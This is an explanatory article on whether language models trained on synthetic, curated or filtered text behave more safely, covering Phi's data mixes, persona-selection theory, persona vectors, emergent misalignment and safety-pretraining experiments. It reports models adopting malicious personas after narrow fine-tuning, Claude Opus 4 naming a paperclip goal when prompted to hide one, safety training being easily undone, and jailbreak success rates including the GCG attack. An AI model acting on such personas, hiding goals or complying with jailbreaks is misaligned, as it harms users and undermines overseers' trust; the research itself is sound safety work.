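# Alignment properties of language models trained mostly on synthetic or curated text

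## Which models are built on synthetic, curated or licensed text?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by training it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. For most models, that writing comes from a broad scrape of the web, which includes encyclopedias and news but also spam, feuds, conspiracy theories and a good deal of fiction about robots that kill people. Some developers instead train on text that other models wrote, on text that resembles a school textbook, or on collections they chose because the law clearly allows it. As assistants, the resulting models might be harder to talk into helping with a crime, and hostile retraining might corrupt them less. They might also know less about the world or refuse clumsily.

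Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a corpus that now usually contains trillions of tokens. Developers often finish pretraining on a smaller, better-chosen mix of text, a step called midtraining. The result is a base model, which continues any text in the same style but doesn't consistently answer questions or decline to. Developers then teach it to do so in post-training, by showing it example conversations, training it on pairs of better and worse answers, or rewarding it for answers that pass some test.

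A base model can imitate many speakers. A persona is the consistent set of traits, values and style that marks one such speaker, and the helpful assistant that users meet is one persona among many. Safety tests mostly examine how consistently a model maintains this assistant persona. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse, and the attack success rate is the share of such attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to kill a process on a computer, because it looks like a harmful one. Emergent misalignment is when fine-tuning a model (training it a little further) on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, leads to broad bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Persona collapse is the loss of a model's ability to keep different personas distinct,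 nuanced and consistent, so that a pirate and a nurse, for example, sound alike. Model collapse is a separate problem in which rare content disappears when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

### Four ways to change the training text

"Synthetic", "clean" and "curated" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An invented forum post illustrates the difference: "landlord kept my deposit so i hid prawns in his curtain rail, took him a MONTH to find them lol. do it, they deserve it".

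A developer who wants text written from scratch does not use the post. The developer gives a topic, such as "disputes over rental deposits", to a generator model, which writes something like "A tenant who disputes a deduction should first write to the landlord and ask for receipts." None of the post's content carries over, including its spelling, grudge and advice. The new passage's facts and attitudes come from the generator model and its instructions.

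In rewriting, the generator model receives the post itself with a request for clear prose and returns: "A tenant hid prawns in a curtain rail after a landlord kept the deposit. The smell took a month to trace. Retaliation of this kind can expose a tenant to a claim for damages." The model has kept the event but changed the voice, dropped "they deserve it" and added a warning that no human wrote.

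Filtering keeps or discards the post without changing its words. A classifier that scores educational value would almost certainly discard it, but a filter for dangerous content, tuned to pathogens and explosives, would keep it despite its malice. Two filtered corpora can therefore differ in whether they include the pages that might affect a model's character.

Selection by legal status depends on who owns the post and how it is licensed. The whole post is included if the forum publishes under an open licence; otherwise it is excluded, as are many harmless pages. This test ignores what the text says, so a corpus of out-of-copyright books can still contain plenty of ugly opinion. The phrase "curated corpus" covers both selection by quality or content and selection by legal status.

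In practice, these categories overlap. Most text described as generated "from scratch" can be traced back to something a human wrote. Filters also reflect a model's preferences. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes selecting web pages with small classifiers trained on about a million judgements from a language model. The corpus behind Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) follows a stricter rule, under which a language model may decide which parts of a page to keep or remove but cannot add any words.

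### The Phi series

Microsoft's Phi models are the usual example of "textbook-trained" models, whose pretraining text is largely synthetic or selected educational material. The training data varies more across the Phi series than that term implies.

phi-1, a small coding model from 2023, had a corpus of 7 billion tokens. Six billion of those were filtered code by human programmers, so the celebrated synthetic textbooks made up only about a seventh. Its successor is the purest case in the family. As *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) sets out, phi-1.5 kept the earlier corpus and added roughly 20 billion tokens of new textbook-like text on common sense and general knowledge, which the developers seeded from 20,000 chosen topics. The filtered code was the only part that a model had not written. That puts the synthetic share near 78%.

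Phi-3 marked a return to web text. *A story of SLM*, a timeline of the family, dates the first Phi-3 models to April 2024 and Phi-3.5 to August of that year. Abdin and colleagues explain that most of Phi-3's training tokens came in a first phase of largely filtered web text, followed by a second phase with a mainly synthetic mix. By token count, Phi-3 is therefore mainly a filtered-web model.

phi-4, from December 2024, has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and went through about 10 trillion tokens of pretraining. Abdin and colleagues give its mix:

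| Kind of text | Share of training | Distinct tokens | Passes over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, human and synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Acquired sources such as academic papers and books | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

Model-written text makes up at least 55% of phi-4's training, and somewhat more if the synthetic part of the code is counted. It makes up less than a fifth of the distinct text, since the two model-written rows total 580 billion tokens out of about 3.3 trillion. The shares differ because phi-4 was trained on a fairly small synthetic dataset nearly fourteen times and on a large human-written one only about once. It is far from obvious which share matters for character, and calling phi-4 "synthetic" implicitly relies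 on the share of training.

The 40% came from about fifty types of dataset, each with its own seeds and sequence of prompts. The developers often started with passages from web pages, books or code repositories, filtering pages for educational potential and passages for factual and reasoning content. A generator model turned each passage into an exercise, a discussion or a worked piece of reasoning, then criticised and revised its draft. For code, the model sometimes worked in reverse, writing a task that an existing snippet would solve. The developers kept the pair only if code regenerated from the task was close to the original. For questions from websites and forums, they generated several answers to each and treated the most common one as correct. They discarded questions on which all the answers agreed (too easy) or were wholly inconsistent (too hard or ambiguous).

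Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic data makes a model more capable, for two reasons. First, a person's solution to a maths problem may begin with the answer, even though the writer had to work it out, and a model learns little from predicting the answer before the steps. A language model generates each token from the ones before it, so its solutions come in an order that another model can follow. Second, web forums are written in a very different style from chats with a language model, so a model that has seen a fact only in forum posts will assign it a low probability in a chat. Rewriting the fact in an assistant's style fixes this. Because of this rewriting, phi-4 had also seen a great deal of assistant-like prose before post-training began.

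The team kept some web text because test models trained only on synthetic text were bad at recalling facts. It accepted slightly lower scores on other benchmarks to fix this.

Later Phi releases mostly build on earlier ones. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a 5-trillion-token corpus that reuses phi-4's synthetic data and applies a better quality classifier, which also covers toxic text. Phi-4-reasoning, released in April 2025, is phi-4 with further fine-tuning. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) attributes gains of 3 to 10% on a hard competition exam to synthetic maths problems, and mentions that the developers added extra safety data near the end. Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) describe the newest Phi release, which also takes images, in *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*. They built it on Phi-4-reasoning with 200 billion tokens of image-and-text data,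 mostly from public datasets, and used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, to replace wrong answers and poor captions in those datasets. They also describe phi-4 as a model of "400 billion unique tokens", which fits its synthetic datasets but leaves out most of the human text.

The Phi line may be near its end as a consumer product. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) announced in November 2026 that a new 2.3-billion-parameter model would replace Phi Silica, the Phi model inside Windows. The technical report had not yet been released, so it was unclear whether Aion Instruct was also trained on textbooks.

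Some projects outside Microsoft use training data that anyone can inspect. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, published Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, stories and blog posts written by an open model. It trained its small SmolLM models partly on a second version of Cosmopedia, but most of their training corpus was web pages selected for educational value. In 2025 the French company Pleias released SYNTH, a wholly synthetic corpus based on about 50,000 Wikipedia articles, and trained very small models on it alone. The SYNTH models are more useful than phi-4 for a clean test of synthetic training, but their small size limits what they can do.

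### Does gpt-oss belong here?

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and alter. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the pretraining text in three sentences. The corpus held trillions of tokens, with a focus on science and technology, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI filtered it for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. The models' knowledge stops in June 2024. The card does not specify how much of the text, if any, a model wrote, so there is little official evidence that the models are textbook-trained, as many people believe.

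In *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, Sean Goedecke guessed from public information that OpenAI had used "a heavily filtered or synthetic dataset". He noted that the model had strong benchmark scores but did poorly on a test of short factual questions, and that it had good knowledge of general science but little of popular culture. He also noted that Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the Phi work at Microsoft, left for OpenAI at the end of 2024. He suggested that OpenAI would want a model that had never learned harmful material, because a company cannot recall open weights once strangers start fine-tuning them.

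Goedecke's bet is reasonable, but none of the clues is specific to synthetic text. A model trained on human text weighted heavily towards science would also know little about film stars. One researcher's change of employer is weak evidence about a corpus. The motive would apply equally to filtering out harmful text, which OpenAI does report. Goedecke also believed that the Phi models were trained only on synthetic data, which is wrong for Phi-3 and phi-4. If gpt-oss really were "basically Phi-5", a large part of its training text would have come from people.

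Jack Morris, a machine-learning researcher, tested this more directly by letting gpt-oss generate text without a prompt, and found that the output hardly resembles web text. This experiment would be informative with a base model, whose unprompted output is something like a sample of its corpus. But the public weights of gpt-oss had been through post-training, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a wide range of coding, maths and science problems, and that alone could make unprompted output very different from web text. The harm filter and the subject focus are documented, but the synthetic share is only a plausible guess, so jailbreak results for gpt-oss are better evidence about filtered text than about model-written text.

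### A question of degree

Since 2022, mainstream training data has become much more like Phi's, so there is no longer a large population of ordinary web-trained models to compare all these with. Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 describes trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-and-answer pairs, instructions and code generated by earlier Qwen models. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes using a model to rephrase knowledge-rich and mathematical texts so that training could revisit the content without repeating the wording. Nvidia has rewritten web pages on a comparable scale for its Nemotron models.

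Filtering is even more common. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares the first-stage data mixes of three recent open models. SmolLM3 combines heavily filtered web text with a 15% share of code and maths. OLMo 3 has the strongest emphasis on science and technology. Marin, by description the most web-heavy of the three, still uses pages selected by a classifier. The study's reference corpus, the older C4, contains only cleaned web text, and few developers would now build a large model on such a corpus.

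Microsoft has also built a model at the opposite extreme. MAI-Thinking-1 trained on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human text. Microsoft AI kept language-model output out of pretraining because it believes that skills a model copies from another model are less steerable and less robust. The team also tried to remove AI-written pages from the text it collected, but doesn't claim to have removed them all. Any recent web crawl contains such pages, so even a 2025 corpus of "human" text probably includes some synthetic text that nobody chose. Comparisons between textbook-trained and ordinary models are therefore between models trained on more and less synthetic text, and that difference has narrowed every year since phi-1.

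### Released models and controlled runs

If phi-4 withstands a jailbreak that works on one of Meta's Llama models, the textbooks in its training data may be the reason, but the two models may also differ in size, architecture and total amount of training. phi-4 was also trained on text generated by GPT-4o, which Abdin and colleagues call its teacher. If GPT-4o's responses are cautious, phi-4 might have learned caution from them, regardless of whether the text was written as textbooks.

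Post-training is the worst of these confounds because developers use it to teach refusal deliberately. phi-4's developers trained it on about 8 billion tokens of example conversations, some about safety, and then ran two rounds of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For the second round, they collected about 850,000 pairs, with answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4 itself, and used GPT-4o to rate them. Some of phi-4's behavior may come from this training. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse illicit requests and resist jailbreaks using a method it calls deliberative alignment. A test of either finished model measures the effects of this post-training along with those of the pretraining data.

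A controlled run removes most of these difficulties. The experimenter pretrains several models that differ only in the text being tested, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from that text. The Phi developers did this early, training two variants alongside phi-1.5 with the same architecture, phi-1.5-web-only and phi-1.5-web, to compare the value of web data with that of their own. For phi-4 they trained 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. They kept code and acquired sources at a quarter of the mix and varied how the rest was divided among synthetic text, rewrites and filtered web text. An even split scored 2.2 points below the final recipe on average, and a mix heavy in synthetic text scored 0.8 above it. The phi-4 comparison covered exams, maths, coding and trivia but not refusals or jailbreaks, so the best-documented controlled runs on textbook data don't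 measure alignment.

Abdin and colleagues observed that the gap in skill between their chosen mix and the synthetic-heavy ones largely closed after post-training. Post-training may also even out differences in character, so an alignment version of the experiment would need to test models after post-training, not only base models.

Results from small models may also not hold for larger ones, and most controlled experiments are small because large runs are expensive. The phi-4 team found that data mixes ranked much the same at 7 and 14 billion parameters, provided the mixes differed enough. Microsoft AI, however, saw a ranking reverse when it compared a science-heavy mix with a code-heavy one, changing only the weights of the sources. The science-heavy mix did better on held-out scientific text in small models. In models with 23 billion active parameters, it led early in training, but the code-heavy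 mix overtook it about halfway through a run of 20 trillion tokens. The team's best guess is that two high-quality but repetitive scientific sources, which made up 11.8% of one mix and 0.3% of the other, helped small models, but large models had little left to learn from them.

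## Why might training text shape an assistant's character?

The main reason to expect a new corpus to change how a model treats people, and not just what it knows, comes from three researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that an AI assistant is something like a character in a story that a language model writes. On their account, the model learned to write such characters from the people, fictional figures and machines in its pretraining text.

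### From predicting text to playing a character

One argument starts from what a model needs to predict text well. In one example, a base model was given the opening of a story about Linda, who wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. In the finished story, David wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Forum threads require the same kind of inference, since the next post depends on who is writing it. Because pretraining rewards accurate prediction, it also rewards working out who is speaking, and a model trained on a broad corpus learns to imitate a very large number of speakers.

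A developer can get a crude assistant from a base model by giving it transcripts of a helpful assistant to continue. Post-training makes that character dependable. *The Persona Selection Model* describes post-training as updating on evidence. After pretraining, the model has a probability distribution over what the assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example pairs a request with an answer, and training on it raises the probability of characters who would answer that way and lowers the probability of those who wouldn't. The result is still a distribution, so a later conversation can shift it again.

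Bayes' rule makes the role of the corpus explicit. Take a malicious assistant M and a benign one B, and train on answers y₁ to yₙ to requests x₁ to xₙ:

P(M | data) / P(B | data) = P(M) / P(B) × [P(y₁ | x₁, M) / P(y₁ | x₁, B)] × … × [P(yₙ | xₙ, M) / P(yₙ | xₙ, B)]

Only the first ratio on the right comes from pretraining. It is a simple form of the alignment prior, which is how likely a base model is to act well or badly when told to play a persona such as an AI assistant. Suppose the odds of malice start at 1 to 100 in a web-trained model and 1 to 10,000 in a textbook-trained one, and suppose a malicious character is 20 times as likely as a benign one to give each harmful answer. Two harmful examples multiply the odds by 400, to 4 to 1 in the first model and 1 to 25 in the second. Two more raise the second model's odds to 16 to 1. These numbers are invented, and real training examples aren't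 independent evidence. Still, the formula implies that a cleaner corpus should help against a few harmful examples but hardly at all against many, and hostile fine-tuning often uses thousands.

The idea predates the name that Marks and colleagues gave it. In a 2022 essay called "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus compared a language model to the laws of physics and the characters in its output to objects that move under those laws. The same model can produce a virtuous character or a dishonest one, so a character's goals need not be the model's goals. Marks and colleagues collected the evidence for this idea, but they credit janus among others and don't claim to have originated the basic idea.

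Some of that evidence is odd behaviour that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. When the Anthropic team began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock motive in stories about AI takeover. Other researchers trained a model to use archaic bird names, and it then gave the number of American states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century. In both cases the model seems to have inferred a whole character from a small cue, using associations from its training text.

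### Evidence from inside the models

Behaviour alone can't show that a misbehaving model is drawing on villains from its training text. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the mechanism in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on bad advice or insecure code until it showed emergent misalignment, and compared its internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They made the comparison with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features, and they trained it on GPT-4o's activity as GPT-4o processed part of its pretraining data.

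The team picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on 44 test questions and artificially strengthened each one to see what it did. Ten stood out, and the most powerful was one they called the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the corrupted models suppressed them. Marks and colleagues point out that the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have amplified something the model already used to represent bad people. A more direct sign came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons in text before it answers. After it was trained with rewards for insecure code, a "bad boy" persona sometimes came up in its reasoning.

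This is good causal evidence about one feature, but the method is biased towards features that began in pretraining, because an autoencoder trained on pretraining text is unlikely to find features that post-training created. Marks and colleagues raise the related worry that reused features may be easier to interpret. Researchers have found features that exist only after post-training. These made up under 1% of the total in one comparison, but they often concern refusal, the behaviour that most safety tests measure.

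Wang and colleagues studied a finished model, so they couldn't tell when the toxic persona had formed. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 of the training snapshots that the developers of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, had published. They looked in each snapshot for persona vectors, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes as patterns of activity that control a model's character traits. The four traits they studied were evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

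A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the team described a character called Alex, who was cruel in one version and harmless in another, and had the snapshot continue from there. A second model discarded continuations that were incoherent or out of character. The persona vector is the difference between two averages:

v = (mean activity while writing cruel Alex) − (mean activity while writing harmless Alex)

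To test a vector, the team added a scaled copy of it to the model's activity while the model answered neutral prompts, and measured how much more of the trait appeared.

Usable vectors existed after 0.22% of pretraining. They may form even earlier, since the method only works on a snapshot that can already write coherent text. The evil vector reached its full effect after roughly 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even by the end. Vectors from the early snapshots could also steer the finished assistant, months of computing later. An early vector had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with its final version, which is a real resemblance because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to zero.

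Post-training changed how strongly the vectors worked. Training on example conversations weakened only the impoliteness vector. The evil and sycophancy vectors weakened at the next stage, when the developers trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning had little further effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthens or weakens a persona but does not create it. Results for their second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar, except that evil vectors from before its 13-trillionth training token had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

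The team never varied the corpus, so the study can't show which text produces an evil vector. Still, the results make it seem unlikely that a textbook-trained model would lack one. OLMo 3's corpus already leans towards science and technology, and 12 billion tokens of it were enough to produce an evil vector. phi-4's training included about 1.5 trillion tokens of filtered web pages, over a hundred times as much. Unless the filters removed nearly all the cruelty, those pages contained plenty of text from which phi-4 could form one too.

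### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

If early tendencies survive post-training, later training might bring them back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and derive it from data compression. A model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well, so compression measures how much of each dataset a model retains. In their theorem, a small amount of new data worsens the compression of each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. The pretraining data for phi-4 had more than a thousand times as many tokens as its example conversations, so on this account new data should erode what the model retains from the conversations more than a thousand times faster than what it retains from pretraining. The theorem assumes that a model learns all the datasets jointly, but developers train on them in sequence.

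Ji and colleagues tested two consequences. To test resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama models on each of three datasets, saving three snapshots during each run. They then trained later snapshots on answers from earlier ones, and vice versa. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by as little as 0.0002 and at most 0.096. This could reflect resistance, but earlier snapshots may also have written more predictable answers.

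To test rebound, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with the most safety training started out safest, but they lost safety fastest and ended up less safe than the others. The decline then levelled off. The same pattern appeared when the training examples were cheerful and gloomy film reviews. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

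For textbook-trained models this would be encouraging, because a model that slides back towards textbooks has a softer landing than one that slides back towards the open web. But unsafe examples push a model towards unsafe answers whatever its pretraining was like, so the fall needn't be a return to anything. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an account in which pretraining has no special place. In its simplest form, their rebound force on alignment is:

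−p × Σaᵢ² + (1 − p) × Σbᵢ²

Here p is the probability of an aligned answer, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token within aligned and misaligned answers. When p is high, the first term dominates and alignment falls; when p is low, the second dominates and alignment rises. The sums grow when answers resemble one another, so narrow fine-tuning data should make a model revert more strongly. Huang and colleagues observed reversals in both directions, and found that a model that had lost its alignment relearned it faster than it had first learned it. Ji's experiments are therefore sound evidence that safety training is easy to undo, but weak evidence that models return to their pretrained state.

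### Does persona talk explain anything?

Explaining a model's cruel answers by a cruel persona is circular if those answers are the only evidence for the persona. A reader made a sharper version of this objection in the comments on *The Persona Selection Model*. The reader argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers with poor training, so persona selection would have explained the result just as well if models fine-tuned on such code had stayed friendly. A co-author of the post replied that the flaws in this code were inserted for no apparent reason, and that the theory only requires malice to become more common than in the original model, even if it remains rare. This is a fair defence of that example, but it doesn't provide the surprising advance predictions that the reader mainly wanted.

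The toxic persona feature partly answers the objection that the explanation is circular, because Wang and colleagues could measure and change the feature separately from the model's answers. Other findings suggest that choosing a character is only part of what happens. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had GPT-4o play 100 assigned personas and fill in a moral questionnaire. It gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. If fine-tuning had only changed the model's default character to a villain, the model should still have been able to play a kind nurse with some nuance, so fine-tuning appears to have damaged its general ability to play characters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that overtraining is a simpler explanation, since stopping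 the fine-tuning early often prevented the misalignment.

Marks and colleagues don't claim that personas explain all of an assistant's behavior. They expect that much more post-training could give a model goals that no character in the corpus has, though in 2025 they saw no sign that their approach was becoming less useful.

### Four predictions for a model raised on textbooks

The most hopeful prediction is that a model trained mostly on synthetic or curated text has fewer bad personas to adopt. Textbooks contain few bullies and swindlers, so a model trained on them should start with low odds of acting like one, and should be harder to jailbreak into doing so. One common jailbreak fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, which Marks and colleagues interpret as accumulating evidence about the assistant's character. A textbook-trained model should need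 more of these examples than a web-trained model with the same post-training. If it needs just as many, the prediction is wrong. Harmful fine-tuning is a less decisive test, because thousands of examples would outweigh any starting odds. That may be why all four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning, despite their different pretraining.

The same shortage of villains could also do harm, because a model trained on few examples of malice may learn too little about it to recognise it well in a user. The prawn-hiding tenant's forum post describes a grudge from the point of view of the person who holds it, while the rewritten version only warns of a claim for damages. A model trained mostly on the second kind of text might refuse any request that mentions poison but help with a cruel plan that is politely worded. The hopeful prediction could still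 be correct, since a model could rarely behave maliciously itself and still fail to recognise malice in others. The prediction of poor recognition would be refuted if textbook-trained models separated disguised harmful requests from harmless lookalikes as accurately as web-trained models of equal general ability.

A third view is that an assistant copies the character of the model that wrote its training text, and that the textbook style hardly matters. Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots already seems to influence new ones. If phi-4 could learn caution from GPT-4o's text, it could also learn the rest of GPT-4o's assistant character, including its blind spots. Work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another's traits from apparently unrelated output, makes this more plausible. Developers could test this view by having two models with clearly different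 characters write textbooks on the same topics, then training an assistant on each set. If the resulting assistants were indistinguishable, or if textbooks by human authors had the same effect, copying would not be the explanation.

Finally, the corpus may make no difference because post-training overrides its effects. Developers all train towards much the same polite helper, and in OLMo-3 the evil vector weakened only during preference training. There is already evidence against the strongest version of this hypothesis. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) gave identical post-training to models with different pretraining text, and the models still differed in their resistance to jailbreaks. But the added text consisted of purpose-written moral reflections, and a chapter on photosynthesis is a much weaker intervention. For textbooks, the hypothesis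 would be wrong if models trained on different corpora still behaved differently after identical post-training, and differed by more than repeated runs on the same corpus do. Finding no difference would support it only if the tests were sensitive enough to detect one.

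## Does removing or rewriting harmful text help?

A developer who finds the tenant's post about hiding prawns in a web crawl can delete it, have a generator model rewrite it as a lesson about revenge, or keep it and label it as harmful. Experiments on these three approaches measure how safely the resulting models behave, which phi-4's controlled runs did not measure.

### Deleting harmful pages

Developers still commonly delete harmful text, hoping that a model won't imitate what it has never read. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), for example, describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text.

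Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested how filtering out toxic text affects models of 1.5 billion parameters. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to contain insults, threats or obscenity, and pretrained models on the documents that scored below various cut-offs. Models trained with stricter filtering wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning for that task. The best model on every recognition test was trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

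Filtering also reduced the models' knowledge. The strictest filter removed 39% of the corpus and lowered question-answering scores by 2.7% on average. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on less text might do worse regardless of which text was removed. However, removing the most toxic 5% of the text lowered scores by 0.7%, while removing the least toxic 8% raised them by 1.7%, so the amount of text can't be the whole explanation.

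Filtering for quality, which is closer to what developers of textbook-style corpora do, had different effects. When the team removed documents that looked unlike Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites, the models got better at answering questions but wrote more toxic text. Books may be part of the reason. In the Pile, another public corpus, they were among the best-written documents and also the most toxic, and leaving them out reduced both toxic output and the models' ability to recognise toxicity. Books can't fully explain the result, though, because removing the highest-quality documents also made output more toxic.

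### A dose of 4chan

If deleting toxic text makes a model worse at recognising it, adding some might help. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They trained Olmo-1B models on a fixed amount of C4 plus 0 to 25% 4chan data, in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice, on 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

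Straight after pretraining, the models' output grew steadily more toxic as the dose rose to 20%. This pattern changed once the team tried to suppress the toxicity. Their main method was steering, which the persona-vector experiments also used. They shifted the activity of 30 attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) away from toxicity as the model generated text. They also tried a polite instruction in the prompt, fine-tuning on example answers, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives average toxicity out of 100 on prompts from Toxigen, a set of statements about minority groups. The number in brackets is the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises as the model gets worse at prediction.

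| Method of suppression | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| Training on preference pairs | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

Weak steering gives the fairest comparison because it barely harmed either model's predictions. Under weak steering, the 4chan model was less than half as toxic as the model trained on clean text. Strong steering lowered the 4chan model's toxicity to 2.6 but made it much worse at predicting text. Steering worked best when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. Above that share, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the model trained on clean text.

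Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. It has more concepts to represent than dimensions to represent them in, so some concepts must lie in similar directions. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ is a vector of length one pointing in the direction of concept i. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, its direction may lie close to that of a common, useful concept, and steering against toxicity then damages that concept too. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare feature fell sharply as the team added more examples of it.

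The evidence from the real models is weaker. Simple classifiers reading the attention heads' activity recognised toxic text about one percentage point more accurately in the 25% 4chan model than in the clean one. The difference was statistically significant but small. The team responds that steering uses only the best heads, and the 4chan model had more heads very good at detecting toxicity.

Writing rude text is also a different problem from helping with a crime, which jailbreak tests measure. Li and colleagues ran one such test on 200 harmful requests using GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to a request so that the model complies. Without steering, GCG succeeded about 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the 10% model. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

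C4 is unusually clean, so an ordinary web crawl may already contain enough abusive text to help. The finding matters more for developers whose corpus resembles the 0% version, such as those who train only on synthetic textbooks.

### Rewriting: the SafeLM models

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep the information in harmful pages but change how a model encounters it. Its SafeLM models have 1.7 billion parameters and use the corpus of SmolLM2, one of Hugging Face's small models, so even the "raw" corpus in the paper's comparisons is close to textbook-style text. Before any post-training, a model trained on the raw corpus still completed 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for SafeLM.

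The team first scored web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages, and the team trained a small classifier on those scores. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored pages by following written instructions. Each page got the higher of the two scores, so few harmful pages were missed but many harmless ones were probably flagged. Models can be bad at scoring harm. Llama 3.1-8B, which the team also tested, gave a 4 to a student's article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation.

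Llama 3.1-8B nevertheless did the rewriting. It turned pages that scored from 1 to 3 into podcasts, lectures and ten other formats, and added context about why the subject is sensitive. The rewritten text totals about 100 billion tokens. One original was a gallery page for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent talks about racism. The conversation opens without naming the place or the year, and it mentions trees that were not in the caption.

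The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They then had Llama turn these into articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education.

In the last step, the team inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text, up to 5% of the text's length, so that the model learned to predict the tag where text was harmful. A generation method called SafeBeam then keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next in each, discards the half where the tag is most likely, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

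All the models then had nearly the same post-training, about a tenth of which consisted of refusals, and afterwards all of them refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared only when the team fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with nothing harmful in it:

| Pretraining text | Attack success after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw corpus | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
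| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus the tag and SafeBeam | about 8% |

Removing harmful text, with no other step, left the model slightly easier to attack than leaving the text in. In Maini and colleagues' figures, rewriting contributed the largest gain (10.2 points), followed by refusal dialogues (8.5) and moral education (5.1), although they credit moral education with the largest. The size of each gain may depend on the order of the steps, since each step built on the ones before it.

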